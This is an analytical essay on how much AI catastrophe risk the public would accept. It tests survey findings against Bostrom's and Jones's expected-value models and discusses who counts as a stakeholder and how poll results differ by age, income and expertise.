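SARA's respondents do not seem to have been unusually cautious for Australians. When they had to choose, 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, and 74% were more worried about too little regulation than too much. In a survey of 2,010 adults that January for the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), 53% at first chose a balanced approach to regulation and 36% chose strict rules "even if it slows innovation". When the pollsters asked those who wanted balance which way they leaned, the total for strict rules rose to 69%, with 22% for minimal rules. The campaign wants clear, enforceable rules for AI, so the two surveys may share a slant, but their results were within a few points of each other even though they asked different questions.

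However, the evidence on how much AI risk people would accept comes largely from these 933 Australians. In the Safe AI Campaign's survey, 63% of Australians thought AI was moving too fast, the same share that Pew found among Americans a few weeks later. This agreement about pace doesn't mean that Americans would also refuse a 1% risk or wait 50 years.

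## Whether risk aversion explains the answers

In the University of Queensland's 2025 survey, half of respondents refused to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. Ordinary risk aversion might be enough to explain their refusal, or the explanation might require extreme risk aversion. Finding out requires a model that puts the risk and the extra years on the same scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has published one, and the economist Charles Jones has another that weighs the risk of extinction mainly against economic growth.

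### Bostrom's model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since we will all die eventually if nobody builds it.

In his simplest version, the world either launches superintelligence now or never does. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, because global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median person is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, better medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for a life expectancy of 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a risk of failure x, launching raises life expectancy if

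(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%.

A launch within these limits would lengthen the average life, but it would not necessarily be right. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and in a preface to the online version he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

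The 60-year case is the closest to the Australian question, and its limit is 33 times the risk that half the respondents refused. The real gap is probably wider, because two things should have made the gamble easier to accept. The survey also offered a solution to climate change, and some respondents may have taken "catastrophe" to mean something less than everyone's death.

Impatience could explain part of the gap. Bostrom also considers people who discount the future by 3% a year, so they value a year of life a decade from now about three quarters as much as a year today. That lowers the limit in the 60-year case from 33% to 15%. For impatience alone to lower it to 1%, people would have to care less than half as much about next year as about this one.

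### How risk averse a person would have to be

To add risk aversion, Bostrom uses a standard formula called constant relative risk aversion. It gives T years of life a value of

u(T) = T^(1−g)/(1−g)

where g measures how risk averse the person is. At g = 0 every year counts the same and she is risk neutral. As g rises, each extra year adds less than the one before, so she is less willing to stake the years she already has on getting more. "Constant relative" means that her attitude depends only on proportions. If she would risk 10 years to gain 20, she would risk 100 to gain 200 at the same odds.

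Now suppose a woman has 40 years left and can have 60 if she accepts a risk x of immediate death. Death leaves no years and has a value of 0, so she is indifferent when

(1 − x) × 60^(1−g) = 40^(1−g)

If 1% is the highest risk she would accept, then 0.99 = (40/60)^(1−g). Taking logarithms gives 1 − g = ln(0.99)/ln(40/60) ≈ 0.025, so g is about 0.975. Anyone who refuses a 1% risk solely because of risk aversion must have a higher g.

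Bostrom cites health economists' estimates of how people value longer and shorter lives, which put g between 0.15 and 0.35. He uses 0.26 as his middle value. The table gives the highest risk of death that people with different values of g would accept.

| g | To have 60 years instead of 40 | To have 80 years instead of 40 | To have 1,400 years instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk neutral) | 33% | 50% | 97% |
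| 0.15 | 29% | 44% | 95% |
| 0.26 | 26% | 40% | 93% |
| 0.35 | 23% | 36% | 90% |
| 0.975 | 1% | 2% | 8% |

Even the most cautious cited estimate gives a limit of 23% for 20 extra years. Adding the 3% discount rate lowers that to about 10%, still ten times the risk in the survey.

A g of 0.975 also has absurd consequences. Suppose someone offered the woman a coin flip, with immediate death on tails and a longer life on heads. At g = 0.26 she would accept if heads gave her about 102 years instead of her 40, but at g = 0.975 heads would have to give her more than 40 trillion.

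However, the published estimates may be too low for this kind of choice. At g = 0.26, a person would accept a 40% chance of dying today to double her remaining life, which few people seem likely to do. Bostrom says that few would accept a 50% chance of dying, even with $10,000 or an extra year added to the prize. People may fear sudden death more than their preferences between long and short lives suggest. That would make a limit well below 23% plausible, though 1% is much lower still.

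The formula doesn't work at g = 1, so economists use the logarithm of T there instead. When g is 1 or higher, zero years of life has a value of minus infinity, so any chance of immediate death, however small, outweighs any benefit. The formula would rate crossing a road to collect a fortune, staying at home and every other option as equally and infinitely bad, because all of them carry some risk of sudden death. Some respondents may really feel that no benefit could justify any risk of catastrophe, but this formula cannot describe them.

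Loss aversion doesn't explain the answers any better. If the woman counts each year she might lose as two, she is weighing a gain of 20 years against a loss that counts as 80, and she should accept the gamble at any risk below 20%. For her limit to be 1%, she would have to count each lost year as about 50.

### Waiting for a safer launch

In the survey's other trade-off, 80% of respondents supported a 10-year delay to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Bostrom's model can also account for this answer, in this case without assuming risk aversion.

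An average of 40 years left corresponds to a death rate of 1/40 a year. At that rate, 22% of people die during a 10-year wait, and the average person lives through 8.8 years of it. Expected years of life are then

8.8 + 0.78 × 0.995 × L

where 0.78 is the chance of surviving the wait, 0.995 is the chance that the launch succeeds, and L is life expectancy after success. Launching immediately gives 0.95 × L. The table adds the 50-year delay that a majority also supported, assuming that it would bring the same cut in risk.

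| Life expectancy after success | Launch now at 5% risk | Launch in 10 years at 0.5% | Launch in 50 years at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 1,330 | 1,094 | 428 |
| 60 years | 57 | 55 | 46 |
| 40 years (no extension) | 38 | 40 | 40 |

A risk-neutral person who cares only about how long she lives should support the 10-year delay if she thinks successful AI would add nothing to her lifespan, and oppose it if she thinks it would add 20 years. The break-even point is about 10.5 added years for the 10-year delay and just under 3 for the 50-year delay. If most Australians doubt that AI will lengthen their lives by even 3 years, which seems likely, they could support both delays without being risk averse.

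These figures are averages, and the model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year. At the death rates Bostrom cites for healthy people in their early twenties, the chance of dying within a decade is under 1%. Someone that young should wait even if she expects 1,400 years of life, because the delay lowers her risk of dying from AI by 4.5 percentage points and adds less than 1 point of risk from other causes. Many respondents may therefore have had a selfish reason to accept a 10-year delay, whatever they believed about the benefits. The 50-year delay is different, because a 25-year-old has a substantial chance of dying before she is 75.

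In Bostrom's own version of the timing problem, the risk falls gradually instead of all at once. Cutting it from 5% to 0.5% over a decade means reducing it by about a fifth each year. On his formula, the best time to launch is then immediately if success brings 1,400 years of life, and in just under two years if it brings 60. Long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow progress. Even then, much of the risk can remain at launch. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a twentieth each year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%.

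Bostrom favours developing AI quickly and then pausing briefly before releasing it, because he thinks safety research would progress fastest once developers had a finished system to test. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and finds that risk aversion lengthens the best delays without changing the pattern much. A poll question about whether AI is moving too fast would not capture this position, which favours speed during development and delay before release.

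### Wealth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster economic growth. The *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones uses the same kind of formula as Bostrom but applies it to consumption, meaning what people can afford to buy each year. His values of g measure how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people consume more, so they are not comparable with the 0.26 for years of life. Economists often use 1, which is logarithmic utility, or higher values such as 2 and 3. When g is above 1, the formula gives only negative numbers, so being dead, at 0, would be better than being alive. Jones therefore adds a constant that makes life worth living.

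In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year people use it. They should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because beyond that point the risk outweighs the growth. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times her yearly consumption of about $40,000, so under this model she should continue.

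How long that takes depends on g. With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises so slowly that people use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but running a 33% risk of extinction. At g = 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk doubles to 2%, the break-even value of life falls to five times consumption. Today's value is already six times consumption, so people should never start using the AI, even with logarithmic utility.

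In a second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, growth is 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for three benefits.

| Utility of consumption | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and a life expectancy of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (g = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| g = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
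| g = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

At g = 2 or 3, money can improve life only up to a ceiling, and Americans are already fairly close to it, so even unlimited wealth is worth only a small risk of death. Longer life has no such ceiling in the model, because it adds the same kind of years that extinction would take away.

This makes the Australians' answers look less extreme. A person with ordinary preferences about money could refuse a risk of 2% or 3% if she thought of AI as a way to get richer. Her refusal is harder to explain if she believed she would gain the 20 extra years. With a life expectancy of 120 years and no extra growth, Jones's formula gives a limit of about 9% at g = 2 or 3.

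Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting would make AI safer, which Houlden (2024) adds to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. Houlden corrected an error in his code in 2025, and in the new version a pause is the best choice under some assumptions. Jones also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's risk is the same. Many people think extinction would be worse, so they would set a lower limit on acceptable risk than he does.

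### Other reasons to refuse

People who refused the gamble may not have believed in the large benefits the survey asked them to assume. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians said AI's potential risks outweigh its potential benefits, up from 52% in 2024. In October 2025, 65% told Roy Morgan that AI creates more problems than it solves. A risk-neutral woman with 40 years left would refuse a 1% risk if she put the chance of getting the 20 years below about 2%. Neither poll shows disbelief that strong, because someone can expect real benefits and still think the risks are greater.

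Responses to the offer on climate change are another sign of disbelief. According to *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, respondents to the university's 2024 survey thought climate change was more likely than AI to cause human extinction. If people in 2025 felt the same way and believed the offer, they would have seen the gamble as removing a greater threat than AI. Refusing it makes more sense if they thought AI would not solve the problem, or that people could solve it without AI.

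Others may have believed they would get the 20 extra years but not wanted them much. Noetel describes the offer as longer lifespans and does not mention better health, so respondents may have imagined two more decades of frailty. Bostrom discusses the view that people gain little from living far beyond 70. He rejects it for superintelligence, which he expects to restore people's youth, but respondents had no reason to assume that. Still, a risk-neutral person would refuse a 1% risk only if she valued those two decades at less than five months of her present life.

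Distrust is a more plausible explanation because it requires a less extreme opinion. Someone told the risk is 1% who suspects it is above 33% should refuse for the sake of her own life expectancy. Few respondents trusted technology companies to keep AI safe, and 32% gave distrust of the companies as a reason people don't use it. About 9 in 10 said safeguards such as independent audits and mandatory testing would increase their trust. If many respondents took the 1% to be a company's promise, they were refusing a much larger risk than the one in the question.

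Many people would also think of their children. A child with 70 years left has more to lose than her parents and gains the same 20 years, which lowers the limit to 22%. Concern for other living people does not lower it much further, because they would share both the benefit and the risk. Bostrom argues that concerns for relatives roughly cancel out in decisions about timing, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while younger people want to save their ageing parents.

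Concern for future generations could make a much larger difference, because extinction would prevent them from ever living. Suppose a woman values the survival of humanity as much as 1,940 extra years of her own life. The gamble then offers her 20 years and puts 1,980 at risk, so the highest risk she would accept is 1%.

However, future people might live longer too. Jones describes a world where the same number of people are born each year, and calculates that someone who counted every year of life equally would accept a 50% risk of extinction to double all future lifespans, or a 20% risk to raise them from 80 years to 100. Caring more about the future can therefore either lower or raise the risk a person would accept. When Jones gives later generations more weight, his limit at g = 2 for unlimited wealth falls from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit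 from 30% to 91%. Concern for the future explains a limit of 1% only if people value humanity's survival for its own sake, or think later generations will get longer lives without the gamble.

The statistician Olle Häggström objects to leaving these people out. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls Bostrom's conclusions reckless and complains that Bostrom can disown them by saying he was only working out what follows from one moral view. Bostrom states that restriction in his subtitle. But Häggström is right that a model of what is good for living people is incomplete if it ignores their wish for humanity to continue.

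Häggström also argues that nobody should take such a risk without people's informed consent. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he would settle for a solid majority of the world's population. A respondent who shares this view might accept dangerous surgery for herself but refuse to let a company risk everyone's life. Starr's estimate that people accept voluntary risks 1,000 times as large as imposed ones did not hold up, but even a ratio of 33 would mean that someone who accepts a 33% risk voluntarily would accept only a 1% risk imposed by others.

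Finally, some respondents may have read 1% only as "a small chance" and not weighed it against 20 years of life as the models do.

None of these explanations has to account for a refusal on its own. Consider a risk-neutral woman who gives the benefits a 20% chance and thinks the true risk is ten times the stated one. She refuses because the gamble offers her 4 extra years on average, which justifies a risk of at most 9%, and she believes the risk is 10%. Neither belief is unusual, but risk aversion alone would have to be far above any estimate Bostrom cites to produce the same answer. Risk aversion probably contributed to the refusals, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for most of them.

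### Whether the refusals are mistakes

Bostrom expects what people say they want to differ from what is good for them according to his model, and he gives several reasons in a footnote. People may have different beliefs about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards. They may care about their families, future generations, or profit and glory. They may also misunderstand their own interests, or give the answer that sounds most respectable.

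Only the last two are reasons to discount an answer. A woman who refuses because she cares about her grandchildren understands her own preferences, but the model omits that concern. If she refuses because she thinks the risk is really 40%, she may be wrong about AI, but she still knows what she wants.

Häggström thinks the model is so far from most people's preferences that they would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000. He predicts that they would dismiss the question rather than name any figure, even 1%. He adds that it would be paternalistic to launch superintelligence on the assumption that people are mistaken about their own wishes. His prediction is a guess, and about half of the Australians did not refuse a 1% risk for a much smaller benefit. Still, he gives a fair warning against treating the model's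 limits on acceptable risk as the true preferences of people who have said otherwise.

### How a survey could tell the reasons apart

Each explanation predicts that people would change their answers if the pollster changed one part of the question.

| Possible reason for refusing | Change to the question | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | Offer an operation with a 1% risk of death that adds 20 years | Most people who refused the AI gamble refuse this too |
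| Disbelief in the benefits | Say that doctors have already confirmed the 20 extra years | More people accept |
| Distrust of developers | Say that independent scientists measured the risk | More people accept |
| Care for future people | Replace a 1% risk of extinction with a 2% risk that half of humanity dies | More people accept, although their own risk is the same |
| Objection to imposed risk | Let each person choose for herself, with no effect on anyone else | More people accept |
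| Misunderstanding | Give separate groups a risk of 0.01%, 1% or 10% | About the same share refuse each time |

The operation is the most useful of these. It keeps the personal risk and the reward but removes AI, the companies and the danger to everyone else. If a man would accept a 20% risk of dying in surgery for 20 more years but refuses a 1% risk from AI, risk aversion cannot explain why his answers differ. The pollster would have to ask the same people both questions, in random order, because someone who has just accepted the operation may feel pressure to be consistent.

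Asking people what they believe would be simpler still. A pollster could repeat the gamble and then ask respondents how likely they think the benefits are and what they think the risk really is. For the 10-year delay, the pollster should ask how many years they expect AI to add to their lives. Under Bostrom's model, support among people with about 40 years left should drop once they expect more than 10 or 11 extra years. If those who expect 30 extra years support the delay as strongly as those who expect none, they are probably not trying to protect their own life expectancy.

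## Who counts as having a stake

The University of Queensland surveyed 933 Australians about a risk that people everywhere would share. Even a perfectly representative sample would show only what Australians think, and someone would still have to decide whether those are the views that matter.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people wants to build a dam, and another 40,000 people live downstream. If 80% of the town and 20% of the people downstream support the dam, support will be 80% in a poll of the town and 32% in a poll of both groups. Both polls can be accurate. A pollster can use statistics to work out how many people to interview in either place, but not to decide whether the people downstream should count.

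A stakeholder population is everyone whose interests a decision affects and whose views should therefore count. For a dam, planners can identify most of these people using a map. Advanced AI could affect anyone alive and many people not yet born, so its stakeholder population has no obvious boundary.

One candidate group is voters in the countries where companies build the technology. They elect the governments that can regulate it, and they would bear much of the cost of regulation. But even within one country, counting only voters leaves out immigrants who live under the same laws but cannot vote. YouGov (2026) excluded them from its early May sample, which it drew to represent adult citizens.

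A broader answer is that all living adults have a stake. American adults are only about 3% of humanity, and a Kenyan who loses her job to an American AI system has no vote in the United States. Children also have a stake because they will live with the results longest, and so do future generations, who might never exist if things go badly. Some philosophers would include any being with interests, such as animals and perhaps future AI systems, if those systems turn out to have experiences.

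### Whether everyone affected should have a say

The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a very inclusive answer in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argued that a group can't settle its own membership by voting, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. Membership therefore needs some other justification, and Goodin thought the best one was the all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. He saw territory and nationality as rough substitutes for this principle, since people who live near each other usually affect each other's interests.

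If only people affected by the actual decision deserve a say, the right to vote depends on the result, which depends on who votes. Suppose Americans vote on whether to build a superintelligence. Foreigners would have a strong claim to a vote if the Americans chose to build it, but none if they chose not to, because life abroad would go on as before. Goodin avoided this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He accepted that this would give nearly everyone in the world a say in nearly everything, and he considered alternatives to a worldwide electorate, such as making states compensate the outsiders they harm.

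Critics think the principle includes too many people. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who want to marry the same woman. Her choice affects all of them deeply, but none of them is entitled to a vote on it. A defender can reply that the men have no right to the outcome they want, whereas everyone has a right not to be killed. On that view, everyone would still have a say about a risk of extinction, though perhaps not about foreign competition for jobs. But this requires deciding which interests count before anyone votes, and people disagree about that too.

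Another objection is that people's stakes are unequal. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that power over a decision should be proportional to a person's stake in it. That seems fairer than giving a full vote to someone the decision barely affects, but it would require someone to measure each person's stake.

A rival view is that only people who must obey a government's laws should choose them. An American rule on licensing AI would not bind the Kenyan worker, so on this view she would have no say in it. She could still demand protection from serious harm, just as a factory's neighbours can demand that it not poison them even though they have no vote on how it is run.

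These objections are mostly about who should hold power, and a survey gives respondents no power. Asking foreigners what they think does little harm, even if only their own governments owe them a vote. Häggström's demand that a solid majority of the world's population consent to the risk goes much further, because it would allow people abroad to block a project.

### People no survey can reach

Pollsters can interview teenagers, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Pew survey that did. Someone else has to answer for small children. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents should cast votes on their children's behalf, and a pollster could do something similar by counting a parent's answer again for each child. But two parents could give opposing answers for the same child. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, mothers were among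 the groups more likely to want AI developed carefully, while fathers were among those more likely to favour speed.

We can at least put a limit on the error from leaving out children. About 22% of Americans are under 18. If every one of them disagreed with the 64% of adults who say AI is developing too fast, about half of all Americans would still hold that view. We can't set such a limit for future generations, because nobody knows how many people there will be.

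Some institutions try to represent people who haven't been born yet. A 2015 law in Wales created a commissioner for future generations. In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo has had residents discuss local policy while imagining that they live several decades from now. Both methods may make people think further ahead, but living people are still guessing what their descendants would want. People in 2100 might wish we had been more careful, or that we had cured their diseases sooner.

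Animals can't answer surveys, but Goodin suggested in 1996 that people who care about nature's interests could represent them in politics. On that view, an ordinary survey already represents animals to the extent that respondents think of them. Respondents probably don't think of them much when asked about the pace of AI.

Proxies can be wrong even about people they know. In a 1998 study that Bostrom cites, Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up in return for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most. The patients' proxies systematically underestimated how much the patients wanted to keep that time. If proxies can misjudge patients they could ask, we should have much less confidence in anyone who speaks for people in 2100.

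### Bostrom's case for counting the worst off more

Even among living people, counting everyone equally is a choice. Bostrom's model of life expectancy leaves out future generations, and he argues that among people alive today, the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain than others from an early launch of superintelligence. The old and sick may die before a later launch. People whose lives are hard have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it brings abundance.

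In the earlier example, a 10-year wait cuts the risk of everyone dying at launch from 5% to 0.5%. Waiting raises a healthy 20-year-old's chance of living to see a successful launch from 95% to 98.5%. For an 80-year-old with a 40% chance of surviving the wait, it lowers that chance from 95% to about 40%. If both expect success to bring many more years of good life, the 20-year-old should want to wait and the 80-year-old should not.

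Bostrom then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. In a group of twenty 20-year-olds and one 80-year-old, if everyone counts equally, waiting gives an average chance of 95.7%, slightly better than the 95% from launching now. If the 80-year-old counts double because she is worse off, the average for waiting falls to 93.2%, so prioritarianism could favour launching sooner.

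The argument depends on who is worse off. An 80-year-old has few years left, but she has already had 80, and a 20-year-old may never get that many. If a full life is about 70 years and anything beyond it is a bonus, the young have the stronger claim and the weighting favours delay. Bostrom disagrees. He imagines a single dose of medicine that could go to either a 10-year-old or a 20-year-old. Both will die at 30 without it, and whoever gets it could live to 50. He sees no reason to favour the 10-year-old just because she has lived fewer years.

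People in poor countries are younger on average, which would give them more reason to wait. Bostrom replies that their remaining life expectancy is still shorter than that of people in rich countries. A more serious problem with his argument is that he assumes the benefits would reach everyone. If only the rich could afford the new medicine, poor people would face the risk of a failed launch without benefiting from a successful one.

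### Caution by age

Bostrom's claim is about what would be good for older people, not how they will answer polls. But if people judged the pace of AI by their own chance of living to benefit from it, older people would be less likely than younger people to say it is moving too fast.

AP-NORC's September poll fits that pattern, according to figures Pointer reported for *The Epoch Times*, and so does Fox's December poll. Fox News (2026) found the opposite a month later. Older people were also more cautious in the Axios Harris poll and in YouGov's early May poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* and YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high*. Age made hardly any difference in Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026).

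| Poll | Cautious answer | Younger people | Older people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right even if progress is slower | 74% of Gen Z, 63% of Millennials | 91% of Boomers | The Daily Beast |
| Fox, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully | Under-30s more likely to say so | 65 and over less likely | Fox News |
| Fox, January 2026 | Use of AI is moving too fast | Under-30s less likely to say so | 65 and over more likely | Fox News |
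| Pew, February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 61–65% in every age group | 61–65% in every age group | Pew Research Center |
| YouGov, early May 2026 | AI is advancing too fast | At most 67% of under-30s | 79% of those 65 and over | Tech Newsday, YouGov |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 70% of under-30s | 60% of those 60 and over | Pointer |

YouGov's figure for under-30s is an upper limit, because 33% of them said the pace was about right. Caution did not rise or fall steadily with age in the Axios Harris results either, since Millennials were less cautious than both Gen Z and Boomers.

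The wording can probably explain the disagreement, since only the December question mentioned competition with China, which may worry older voters more. The type of sample cannot explain it, because Fox got opposite results from two samples it drew the same way.

That does not explain AP-NORC's result. Younger people may have become more alarmed over the summer, or chance may have exaggerated the gap. AP-NORC's margin of error was 6.6 points for a group of 405 respondents. If the poll included about 400 people under 30 and 700 aged 60 or over, chance could produce a difference of about 8 points, and the 10-point gap is only slightly larger than that.

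Two other polls suggest that age matters little. A CBS News poll in September found that views on AI don't closely follow age. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reports a Gallup survey in which 49% said AI threatens to harm humans and society, and the same share called it just the latest in a long line of useful technologies. Answers varied little with age but a lot with experience of AI. Among people who used generative AI every day, 71% saw it as another useful technology, compared with 35% of those who never used it.

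In the same survey, 43% of adults under 30 used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 19% of seniors. Young people are not clearly more favourable despite using it more, so something else seems to make them warier, and concern about jobs is a plausible reason. YouGov found that young adults worried more than older people about AI replacing jobs they depend on, although they were also more likely to expect economic gains that benefit everyone.

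Older people are less sure what to expect of AI. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026), 48% of under-30s and 35% of people 65 and over thought AI would be bad for society over the next 20 years. But 21% of the older group were unsure, compared with 8% of the younger group. Leaving out unsure respondents reduces the gap from 13 points to 8.

The polls therefore give little support to the idea that older people want AI developed faster. Even in AP-NORC's poll, 60% of older people said it was moving too fast. However, none of these questions mentioned longer life, and older people who don't expect AI to extend their lives have no reason to answer as Bostrom's model suggests. To test the argument, a pollster would have to ask people of different ages how much they expect AI to extend their lives, and then whether they would wait for a safer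 version.

### Income and health

Lower-income Americans are less optimistic about AI than richer ones. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 59% of people with household incomes below $50,000 thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 26% thought the reverse. Among those with incomes above $200,000, 30% expected more harm and 60% expected more good. Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* (November 2025) found that voters with household incomes below $50,000 were less likely than others to call AI a good thing for their current jobs, their daily lives or society.

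We would expect the opposite if poor people saw AI as their best chance of a better life. They may be thinking about their jobs. In YouGov's early May poll, 56% of people with household incomes below $50,000 were worried about AI replacing jobs, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes, according to Tech Newsday. Poorer people would gain the most from a superintelligence that made everyone rich, but could end up worse off if AI merely replaced their labour.

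Fear of inequality does not seem to explain the difference. In the December Fox News poll, 37% of voters with household incomes below $50,000 expected AI to widen the income gap, compared with 49% of those with higher incomes. These questions also concern harm and benefit, so they don't show whether poorer people would slow AI down more than richer people would. A low income in the United States would also be high in much of the world.

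None of these polls reports results by health, although Bostrom's argument is strongest for the seriously ill. A man with incurable cancer may not live to benefit from a safer launch in ten years. Pew's target population also excludes nursing home residents, many of whom are old and ill. A pollster could ask respondents whether they have a life-threatening illness and compare those who do with healthy people of the same age. Without that comparison, we don't know whether seriously ill people want AI sooner.

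### AI researchers as judges

AI researchers can help estimate how likely a harm is, but it is less clear that they should decide how much risk everyone else must accept. An engineer can estimate the chance that a bridge will collapse, but the people who cross it also have a view on what chance is acceptable. Some people would leave both questions to researchers, on the grounds that they understand AI better than the public does.

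*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compared researchers around the world with the British public. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* compared experts with American voters. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), a German study, compared academic experts with the general public.

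| Comparison | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers, June–July 2024 | British adults in separate surveys from 2023 |
| *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* | 118 authors from leading AI conferences, October 2023 | 396 registered US voters, October 2023 |
| Brauner and colleagues | 119 academic experts | 1,110 members of the public |

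Researchers and the public differ most on AI's benefits. In O'Donovan and colleagues' comparison, 87% of researchers thought the benefits outweighed or equalled the risks, while 57% of the British public did. Among the public, 36% thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

Experts in the American study were also less likely than voters to want AI slowed, and more likely to want its pace maintained or accelerated, when given those three options and an indefinite pause. Voters rated the 18 risks in the survey as more likely and more damaging than experts did, so the two groups could disagree about pace even if they were equally willing to take risks.

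Brauner and colleagues asked experts and members of the public to rate short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or AI regarding humans as a threat. Experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did, and they also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when they judged a scenario's overall value. If that is right, convincing the public that the experts' estimates are correct would not remove the whole disagreement, because the two groups would still weigh the same risks and benefits differently.

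Experts and the public agree more about which harms matter. Researchers and the British public both most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. In the American study, both groups thought existential risks such as the collapse of civilisation were less likely than economic or ethical harms but would do more damage. More than half of each group wanted international treaties and organisations to manage the risks, and few wanted to leave that to technology companies. In Germany, experts and the public gave similar ratings to AI that diagnoses patients and to its use by criminals, but disagreed about letting it decide legal cases or make political decisions.

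When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3% named an existential risk. This is compatible with the earlier survey of AI authors, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5% or 10%. A researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of disaster and still worry most about misinformation, which she sees every day. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the earlier survey for treating researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future.

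These samples are too limited to establish what experts in general think. Only about 5% of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues contacted completed the survey, which was available only in English. In the American study, 118 of the 8,000 experts emailed gave complete responses, or about 1.5%. The invitation mentioned AI risks, so experts who already worried about them may have been more likely to respond. If so, the true gap between experts and voters is wider than the study found. After weighting, the study's sample of 396 voters was only about as informative as a simple random sample of 141. In the German study, each participant rated 15 of 71 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated each one.

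Researchers also differ from the public in ways unrelated to expertise. O'Donovan and colleagues' sample was 81% men. Fox News found in January that among American voters, men were less likely than women to say the use of AI is moving too fast. Gender may therefore explain some of the gap between experts and the public. Researchers' careers also depend on AI, which gives them a stake of their own.

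### Speaking for stakeholders

No one can check whether "stakeholders want AI slowed down" until the speaker names the stakeholders and the decision they have a stake in. Residents near a proposed data centre, for example, have a special claim to be heard about the building, but not about whether a company should train a superintelligence.

The speaker also has to say how much each person counts. Weighting people by age would matter little, because in every poll here that gives figures by age, most people in each age group chose the cautious answer. A majority would still choose it if the old or the young counted double. Replacing the public with AI researchers could make a bigger difference, and so could adding the roughly 97% of humanity who are not American adults.

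Someone who argues that old people would benefit from faster AI may be right about their interests. But if he claims to speak for them, he has to address the fact that most of them say AI is moving too fast. Future generations can't be surveyed, so someone who claims to speak for them should state what he assumes they would want and why.

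## What samples from many countries show

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and there is "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*), but it does not specify which public.

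The institute cited its own survey as evidence that buy-in was lacking, since 64% of the American adults surveyed wanted to hold superhuman AI back or never build it. How much that proves depends on whose support is needed to lift the ban. If people in every country have to agree, a sound American poll can show enough opposition to keep the ban in place. The poll shows very little if most of humanity has to agree, because American adults are about 3% of humanity.

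The institute's leaders claimed more than the survey could support. The institute had surveyed only Americans, but its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that it had asked humanity whether AI developers' plans were OK, which the developers had never done, and had found that people thought them unacceptable. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone, including anyone undecided, except the 5% who supported unregulated development.

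More than 50,000 people signed the statement, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. That is far more people than most polls survey, but because the signatories chose to take part, their number doesn't show how common their view is. A petition for faster development might also attract 50,000 people.

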